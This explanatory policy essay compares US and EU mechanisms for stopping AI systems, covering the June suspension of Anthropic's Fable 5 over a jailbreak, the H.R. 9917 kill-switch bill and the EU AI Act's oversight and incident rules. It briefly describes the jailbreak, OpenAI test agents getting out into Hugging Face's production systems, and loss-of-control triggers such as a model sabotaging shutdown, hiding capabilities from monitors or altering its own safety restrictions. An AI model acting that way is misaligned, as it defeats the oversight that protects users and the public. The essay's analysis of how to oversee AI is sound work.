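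Neither ground fits well. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order covered Canadians as well as Russians. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown points to three published opinions in which the department treated remote use of software as outside its export rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

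The government could argue that a foreign rival might copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the government. The export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and he thinks some of a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. But a ban on all foreign access would then depend on proof that Anthropic's filters were failing to block those answers, which was the point in dispute.

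No court settled the legal questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026), but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The department could therefore try the same legal theory again.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June, did not supply the missing authority. It sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Perez points out that the order expressly declines to authorise compulsory licensing and does not specify who may halt a deployment. Still, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials complained Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who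 runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway. That threat makes the scheme much less voluntary than its text suggests.

### What the jailbreak proved

Lutnick's letter named a general risk but gave Anthropic no specific facts to answer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's evidence was verbal and the jailbreak was little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process, but disputed that a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

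David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a much more alarming account. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model.

Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several less capable models found the same flaws. Fable 5 had written code to exploit only one of the flaws, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside experts also supported its position. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists asked the government to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask.

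Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on a risk evaluation, not a phone call. He acknowledged that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision, and said no such review was necessary. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

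The public evidence favors Anthropic's view of how dangerous the jailbreak was, but it doesn't settle whether the company should have paused the model while it checked. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that there was no jailbreak, but he still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down.

### Access returns in stages

On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence the department had relied on, what criteria it would use to restore access and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for a reply by 26 June.

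On that day Lutnick wrote to Anthropic to allow a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

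Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company had also committed to looking for and fixing security risks, working with the government on protocols for current and future models, and reporting malicious activity.

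The restart followed a sensible sequence, with a technical fix and a limited return before the full one, but its conditions were less satisfactory. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The objection is fair, although the law firm had represented Legion LegalTech against the government. Anthropic has to keep the approval of an official who can change his mind without explaining what would satisfy him.

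### The AI Kill Switch bill

Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the June order and the Hugging Face breach.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market cloud prices. The bill applies to companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting affiliates' revenue. It exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's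 cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions every year.

Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving a service to an earlier version. The Secretary would have to consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure as well.

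The power to order a stop depends on a "covered incident", which means any of these events outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
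- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights.

Only the second event requires harm. The last is broad enough to cover much ordinary agent misbehaviour, but the Secretary's response must be proportionate.

The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need the agreement of either. A company that receives an order must preserve the weights and operating records, tell operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks compliance by audit, inspection or other technical means, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

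A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no criteria for letting the system run again, so an order could last indefinitely unless the Secretary or a court ended it.

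The bill requires companies to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If the Medicare break-in had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to Washington, and the bill does not require anyone to tell the Australians.

Penalties reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency provisions, such as defying an order. The company is liable for them, and no named person has to have the power to carry out a stop or be accountable for failing to do so.

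The bill is not law. The U.S. House record lists it as introduced on 23 July, and Perez wrote in early October that Congress had not enacted any regime for stopping AI. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of an AI safety bill on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's main test. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

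*Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes a bill under which independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The government would then have to persuade a federal judge to halt the model, because only a judge could do so.

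Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft represented the policy framework the company had published in June. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic used that framework to ask for government authority to block or delay dangerous deployments, and named four catastrophic risks. The draft's grounds for stopping a model do not include the fourth risk, AI that speeds up the development of AI.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. That depends partly on whether the June order was lawful. If it was, the government can already act without a judge, and a law that confined it to the new route would reduce its power. If the order was unlawful, the draft would give the government a new but narrow power. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after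 a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after the criticism, Anthropic called wording on overriding state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. That promise does not change the threshold for stopping a model.

### The June facts under each proposal

| | June order | H.R. 9917 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials | Federal judge |
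| What the government must establish | Unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold |
| When the model stops | The same evening | On the Secretary's order, even during an appeal | After the judge rules |
| Likely result in June | Complete withdrawal | No valid order | No order on the public evidence |

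H.R. 9917 would probably not have authorised the June stop, even though its sponsors cite it. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked. The model did not resist a shutdown, hide anything or pursue a goal of its own, and nobody died. A Secretary could argue that a jailbroken model is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but that would stretch the bill's loss-of-control language to cover misuse by people. The bill's exemption for structured testing would probably also cover what the researchers did.

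That exemption could also cover the sponsors' other example, since OpenAI's agents were being tested when they reached Hugging Face. The bill defines one type of structured testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, so the Secretary could argue that the exemption ended when the agents got out. The text on Lieu's site has a print date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, which may explain why it does not address this problem. Congress should clarify whether the exemption still applies after agents escape before relying on the bill to stop a similar incident.

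If the Secretary had found a valid trigger, the order could have come as fast as Lutnick's. Anthropic would have had until Sunday evening, 14 June, to ask for reconsideration, and would have received an answer or an automatic refusal by 19 June. The bill might also have made a narrower stop possible, because it requires the ability to suspend a pattern of use. Anthropic eventually used a classifier to block the pattern in Amazon's report, but training it took time, so a company would need cruder controls ready for the first few hours.

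Under Anthropic's draft, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online. A registered evaluator could have taken up to three days to pass on a completed assessment, and a judge would then have had to hear the case. The government would have needed to connect a few software flaws to an imminent billion-dollar cyberattack. Anthropic's lawyers would have answered that eight other models could write the same exploit. The government might have had stronger classified evidence, but would have had to show it to the judge.

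### Whether a judge should come first

The main argument for executive power is that the executive can act quickly. A jailbreak that really unlocked dangerous abilities could spread online within hours, and nobody can recall attack code once people have copied it. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems for about two and a half days, less than the 72 hours that Anthropic's draft would give an evaluator to file a report. Intelligence agencies may also know things that they can't quickly put before a court. Mowshowitz criticizes the June decision but thinks the White House needs this power and deserves some deference when it declares an emergency.

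A fast decision can still be a bad one, and mistaken stops do damage. In June, security teams lost a tool they used to find flaws before attackers did. There was also reason to worry about motive. The administration had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. This doesn't prove that Lutnick acted out of hostility, but hostility is hard to rule out when the government can stop a model without publishing its evidence.

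A judge would make the government state its case and would apply the same test to a company that officials dislike as to one they favour. Prior review also avoids the risk that a later lawsuit never reaches a decision. Anthropic negotiated with the department instead of suing, and its customer's case ended when the controls did. A company that needs officials' goodwill for its next release will often negotiate too.

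Requiring court review before the government stops a model also creates a problem if the model keeps running while the court considers the evidence. Federal judges can issue temporary orders quickly, but they would be relying on technical evidence largely from the company or evaluators it pays. A threshold of $1 billion or 50 casualties also makes early action difficult, because the signs of a serious problem are often ambiguous before the harm occurs. A judge's order would still depend on the company's cooperation, a limitation that DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes in H.R. 9917.

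The stronger design would let an official stop a model at once, but only for a few days unless a judge extended the order on evidence the company could challenge. A seven-day limit would have brought the June dispute before a judge by 19 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and the government would have had the burden of proof. H.R. 9917 could adopt this design by adding an expiry clause and a test for restart. The bill would also need to specify whether misuse by people is a ground for stopping a model, since that was the government's whole case in June.

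## The EU AI Act's rules on oversight, suspension and incident reports

The EU AI Act puts the duty to stop a dangerous AI system first on the companies that supply and use it, and lets public authorities step in if those companies fail to do so. The most extensive duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants. In July 2026, the EU postponed most of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

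Suppose a supermarket chain uses an agent to hire shop staff. The agent ranks applications, invites the highest-ranked candidates to interview and emails rejections to the rest. It treats a long gap in a CV as a sign of unreliability, so it rejects many women returning to work after having children. The chain is the operator, and the software company that built the agent is the provider.

### Which agents are high-risk

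The Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes this as a deliberate choice to regulate AI systems whatever their architecture. The 2026 amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess systems before sale.

Whether an agent is high-risk therefore depends on its job. Annex I of the Act covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. An agent that answers customers and issues refunds mostly faces transparency and data protection rules, unless its work feeds into something like a credit decision. The purchasing agent that ordered too many gloves would also fall outside the high-risk rules, so they would not require the wholesaler to appoint an overseer, suspend the agent or report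 what it did.

Article 6 lets a provider exempt a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task. An agent that only books interview slots might qualify. The supermarket's agent could not, because it profiles people, and the Act always treats profiling for a listed use as high-risk. The provider makes this assessment itself, but authorities can ask to see it and can overrule it under Article 80.

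An employer can also create a high-risk system by accident. If the supermarket used a general office agent to rank job applicants, Article 25 would make the supermarket the provider, with all of a provider's design duties. The original developer would then normally have to provide information and technical access, unless it had clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Many developers will probably include such a statement.

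The Act excludes AI systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This exclusion could arguably cover internal research agents like some of those at OpenAI, even though such agents caused the most serious incidents of the summer.

### What applies in December 2026

The European Union made the postponement through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its stated reasons include delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline that has since been updated. The table gives the position for the supermarket's agent.

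| Rule | What it provides | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Provider and operator support AI literacy among the staff who work with the agent | Applies, but requires no particular level of knowledge |
| Article 50 | People who chat with the agent learn that it is an AI system | Applies |
| Articles 14, 20 and 26 | Human oversight and a stop, corrective action, suspension by the operator | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
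| Article 73 | Reports of serious incidents | Applies since 2 August 2026, with little effect so far |
| Articles 79 to 82 | National authorities investigate and restrict AI systems | Apply since 2 August 2026, but the high-risk requirements are not yet enforceable |
| Article 93 | The Commission restricts or recalls a general-purpose model | Applies since 2 August 2026 |

For AI in regulated products, the postponed duties start on 2 August 2028.

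EU lawmakers postponed the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements, but not the later chapter on incidents and enforcement, which includes Article 73. That article binds providers of high-risk systems, so a provider can argue, probably correctly, that it has nothing to report until the classification rules apply. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have less room for this argument because Article 55 already requires them to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI.

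National enforcement may also start late. In practice, it can begin only once a member state has set up its authority, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

Even after December 2027, the high-risk rules won't cover every recruitment agent. A system that a provider first sold before that date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and one lawful sale also exempts later copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a supermarket could use an unchanged older agent indefinitely. Providers therefore have a reason to launch just before the deadline. The exemption may not last long for agents, because developers often replace the underlying language model. That seems to be a significant design change, although the Omnibus doesn't settle whether it is.

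### Building in a stop

To see the whole procedure, suppose that the provider first sells the agent in January 2028, when all the rules apply to it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people the operator assigns to this task must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output. They must also be able to ignore or reverse a result, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the operator to carry out.

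A safe state is harder to define for a recruitment agent than for a machine. If the agent stops halfway through a batch, some applicants will have received rejections and others will have heard nothing. A sensible stop would hold all outgoing email and keep the applications and rankings for review. The email and applicant systems would also have to enforce the stop, since the agent might not follow an instruction to stop.

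*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts after launch in ways nobody can trace. For example, an overseer who learned in January how the agent ranks people would have little use for that knowledge by June.

Article 14 also mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces. The system must be supplied to the operator in a form that enables overseers to remain aware of this tendency. This is a weak requirement because a person can know about automation bias and still show it, so a training slide might satisfy the rule without improving any decision.

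### Suspending the agent

On 3 March 2028, a recruiter at the supermarket notices that the agent has rejected three strong candidates, all of whom had taken time out for children. On 7 March, an analyst finds that the agent has passed 10 of 40 applicants with a career break and 100 of 200 without one. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance.

Article 26 requires the supermarket to monitor the agent and to act when it has "reason to consider" that normal use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the supermarket must then suspend use of the system and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. Friday's three rejections probably don't meet that test, though they are a good reason to check. Tuesday's figures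 do meet it, because the word "may" means the supermarket doesn't need proof of discrimination.

The duty to suspend refers to use that follows the provider's instructions. If the supermarket had ignored an instruction to have a person check every rejection, it would have breached another part of Article 26, but the duty to suspend would apply less clearly. Operators would be unwise to rely on this gap, since misuse is an equally good reason to stop using the system.

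By suspending the agent, the supermarket protects only its own applicants. The provider may have sold the same agent to thirty other employers. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must tell its customers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also inform the authority and investigate the causes with the operator that reported the problem.

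### Reporting and investigating

Unlawful discrimination can count as a serious incident, because the definition includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The supermarket must tell the provider immediately and then the authority. The text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limits are as follows:

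- 15 days in most cases
- 10 days if someone has died
- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states

The reporting period can start when the operator becomes aware of the incident. If it starts when the supermarket's analyst learns of the incident on 7 March, the provider has until 22 March to report it, even if the supermarket is slow to tell the provider. If the agent has rejected mothers in several countries, the deadline might be 9 March. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

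After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Deleting the rule about career gaps on Tuesday afternoon could destroy the evidence of why the agent applied it. Suspending the agent is the better first step because it stops the harm and leaves the evidence intact.

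The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. In the 15-day case, it might not have to act until 29 March, more than three weeks after the analyst's discovery. The Act depends on the two companies to stop the harm in the meantime.

Providers also lack final guidance on what to report. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, for consultation, on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025).

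### What the authorities can do

Under Article 79, a national authority evaluates any AI system that it suspects poses a risk. If it finds a breach, it orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, and under Article 81 the Commission settles any dispute. Article 82 also lets an authority demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. This power is useful for agents because they may fail in ways that lawmakers didn't anticipate.

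The responsible authority depends on who made the underlying model. If the provider built the recruitment agent on another company's model, a national authority supervises the provider. If the same corporate group developed both, under the Omnibus the AI Office alone supervises the provider, and incident reports go to that office. The supermarket remains under national supervision in both cases, so one faulty agent could involve two supervisors. A national authority can ask the AI Office to look into a provider, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will act, which is a long time when an agent sends rejections every day.

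The AI Office can inspect premises, order access to a system and require a company to keep its records. If a company defies a corrective order, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. The Office can also accept a company's commitments, make them binding and close the case. It may reopen the case if the facts change, the company breaks its commitments or the information behind the decision proves wrong. These conditions are more precise than the terms Commerce Secretary Lutnick set when he readmitted Anthropic's models.

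Article 93 covers the general-purpose model that an agent runs on. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses. The Commission has therefore had a statutory power to restrict a model since August. Congress had never given the US government such a power when the government acted in June. The Article 93 procedure usually starts with an evaluation and a dialogue, so it is unlikely to produce a shutdown the same evening.

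### What the Act leaves to the company

Perez found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed. He credits the AI Act with including one, but objects that such provisions rarely specify who may stop the system, when they may do so, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves the operator free to organise its own staff. The supermarket could give its recruiter authority to overrule a ranking but not to halt hiring in 200 shops. The company has the duty to suspend and would normally be the one fined under the Act, but the Act doesn't identify who inside the company must give the order. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, makes the same complaint and adds that the systems penalise the person who is supposed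 to override them.

The Act also doesn't specify how much evidence a stop requires. The analyst's table would meet the "reason to consider" standard, but the Act sets no figure for how different two groups' results must be, or how many applications someone must check. The supermarket could choose a figure in advance, for example by pausing the agent whenever one group's pass rate falls below 80 per cent of another's. That rule would have paused the agent on 7 March, when the ratio was 50 per cent.

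The biggest omission is that Article 26 tells the operator to suspend use but not when it may resume, and nobody outside the company has to agree to a restart unless an authority has intervened. If the provider substantially modifies the agent, it must repeat its pre-sale assessment. For recruitment systems, the provider does that assessment itself, so the company that built the faulty agent also certifies the repair. The supermarket should at least rerun the 240 applications through the corrected agent and have someone who isn't under pressure to fill vacancies review the results.

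### Whether overseers can do the job

These rules assume that the people assigned to watch a system will notice its faults and act on them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and compared what they expect of people with research on how people behave. He concluded that people cannot perform the functions the policies give them. He also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable and letting vendors and agencies avoid accountability. The paper reviews existing evidence and concerns government decisions, so it doesn't show that oversight must fail in a supermarket.

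*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, describes a later experiment that comes much closer to the supermarket's situation. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some worked with a system that discriminated, others with one programmed to be fair. The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, though their own prejudices still had an effect. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

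This is strong evidence against relying on a recruiter to catch a biased ranking. The participants were professionals in the relevant fields, and the task was the kind of decision the Act classes as high-risk. But it was an experiment, in which nobody lost a job or faced a discrimination claim.

Kyra Wilson and colleagues found a similar effect in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They had 528 people choose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, people selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, people followed its recommendations in up to 90 per cent of cases.

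In both experiments, the system made recommendations and a person made the final choice. Agents that act on their own are likely to be harder to oversee, because the person must interrupt an action already under way. The closest evidence is Anthropic's experiment with its programming agent, in which testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as the session went on. The task was different, but a recruiter who approves hundreds of rejections faces the same monotony.

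Defenders of human oversight can reply that these studies tested particular designs, and that better ones exist. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested some of these on 199 people. They used "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by having them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. It reduced over-reliance more than showing people an explanation of the AI's advice. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an employer in a hurry would be tempted to remove them. In Wilson's study, taking a test of unconscious associations before the task made people 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes.

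The reply is partly right, but improvements like these would leave much of the bias in place. A more promising approach is to change what the overseer looks at. The fault in the supermarket's agent was not visible in any single CV but was obvious in a table of 240 results. An overseer who receives such a table every day and can suspend the agent has a much easier task than one who must spot bias in each ranking. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, so the case for it relies more on reasoning than on data. The Joint Research Centre's result also supports more effort by providers, since a fair system improved decisions that human review had failed to correct.

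Separate EU rules on automated decisions and platform work also give rights to the people affected. Neither those rights nor Article 14 will help much if the reviewer just repeats the agent's answer, and a weak reviewer may be blamed for that answer.

### Who pays from 9 December 2026

The AI Act sets penalties for breaches but doesn't provide compensation. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, provides it in some cases. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

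The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless. This applies to both the company that built an agent and the maker of a defective component, which could be the language model inside. Liability can extend to defects that arise after sale, such as those caused by a bad update or a missing security fix, as long as the product remains within the manufacturer's control. The directive does not normally cover operators, but an operator that substantially modifies an agent without the manufacturer's involvement takes on a manufacturer's liability.

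The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove what went wrong inside a piece of software, which has often been difficult. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. It will presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A missing stop function could therefore help an injured person win compensation once Article 14 applies. Until then, the claimant can argue that the agent was unsafe but cannot rely on a breach of Article 14. Courts also consider an official recall or other safety intervention when deciding whether a product was defective.

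The rejected mothers would gain little from the directive, which compensates individuals for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property and loss of data outside professional use. Discrimination and purely financial loss don't qualify on their own. A woman who lost the chance of a job would normally have to sue the supermarket under national equality law, and the supermarket would then rely on its contract with the provider to recover its losses. The glove supplier could not use the directive either, because its loss was commercial. Someone whose household agent deleted family photographs would have a much stronger claim.

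The Commission proposed a separate directive to help people sue over harm from AI where someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025. National law still decides most claims against operators. For a company that uses an agent, the contract with the provider will often matter more than the new directive. Who pays for a suspension is best negotiated before the agent goes live.

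## The right of an affected person to human review

The AI Act's oversight duties fall on companies. A person whom a system has rejected, suspended or fined needs a separate right to have a human review the decision. In Europe, the best-tested such right is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola have done much to establish what it means.

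Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. Three of the messages gave no details of the alleged fraud. The drivers sued in Amsterdam and lost in March 2021, but three of the four won on appeal on 4 April 2023. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on two related cases the same day. In one, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* case notes, private hire drivers in Britain wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated their ratings. In the other, drivers asked Ola about their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how it allocated rides.

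### What Article 22 grants

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Metikoš (2023), a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, describes it as a prohibition. On that reading, a company needs a justification for making such a decision even if nobody has complained.

A company may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

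An AI agent that decides such things on its own can fall under Article 22, as older software does. The supermarket's recruitment agent, which emailed rejections without human approval, would almost certainly be covered. Article 22 would not help the glove supplier, because the purchasing agent placed orders with a business and made no decision about a person.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company that puts an employee somewhere in the process can argue that it doesn't apply. The EU's Court of Justice made that argument harder in December 2023, when it held that a credit agency's automated score can be a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The Amsterdam court had already considered what the employee has to do for a decision not to count as solely automated.

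### What Uber's two reviewers did

Uber said that software called ERAF looked for fraud using dozens of rules and that two members of an operational risk team then made the final decision, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati. Uber also said its internal protocols required them to examine other facts as well as the software's output. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* adds that the two had to agree. The district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

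The appeal court found that the two employees' reviews of three drivers' cases were little more than "a purely symbolic act" (Turner, 2023). Uber didn't explain how the employees had influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible enough for the court.

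The ruling is as much about proof as about review, since Uber's staff may have studied all four files carefully but the company could not show it. The interview is better evidence that a person took part than that the person was open to persuasion. BDK Advokati draws a stricter standard from the case, under which the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

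The Ola case left less room for dispute. The company deducted money from drivers' pay when its system classified a ride as invalid, and in 2021 the district court treated these penalties as automated decisions. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) discusses this finding among others.

To respond, the drivers also needed to know the allegations against them. Uber argued that its fraud checks were trade secrets and that explaining them would help people evade them. The appeal court held that this did not justify refusing the information altogether. In October 2023 the drivers' union ADCU announced in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* that a court had penalised the company for failing to comply with the ruling.

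In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824.99 million. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, reports that the Dutch authority found no human intervention in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud or in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Uber plans to appeal. It denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says the fraud suspensions were usually brief, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026).

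That a block was short is a weak defence, since a driver earns nothing from the app while blocked. The case also shows how slowly outside enforcement works. The French complaint behind it, on behalf of more than 170 drivers, dates from 2020. The fine came six years later and may deter other platforms, but it was too late to get anyone driving again.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, avoids the argument over "solely" by requiring a human being to make the most serious decisions. Article 10 applies this requirement to any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, and to any decision that does equivalent harm. Software can still recommend such a decision. The rule protects self-employed workers as well as employees.

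Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee their systems, and those staff need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. A platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing this work. Article 22 of the GDPR contains no such protection. The protection matters because a manager may soon regard an employee as a problem for repeatedly reinstating drivers the software has flagged.

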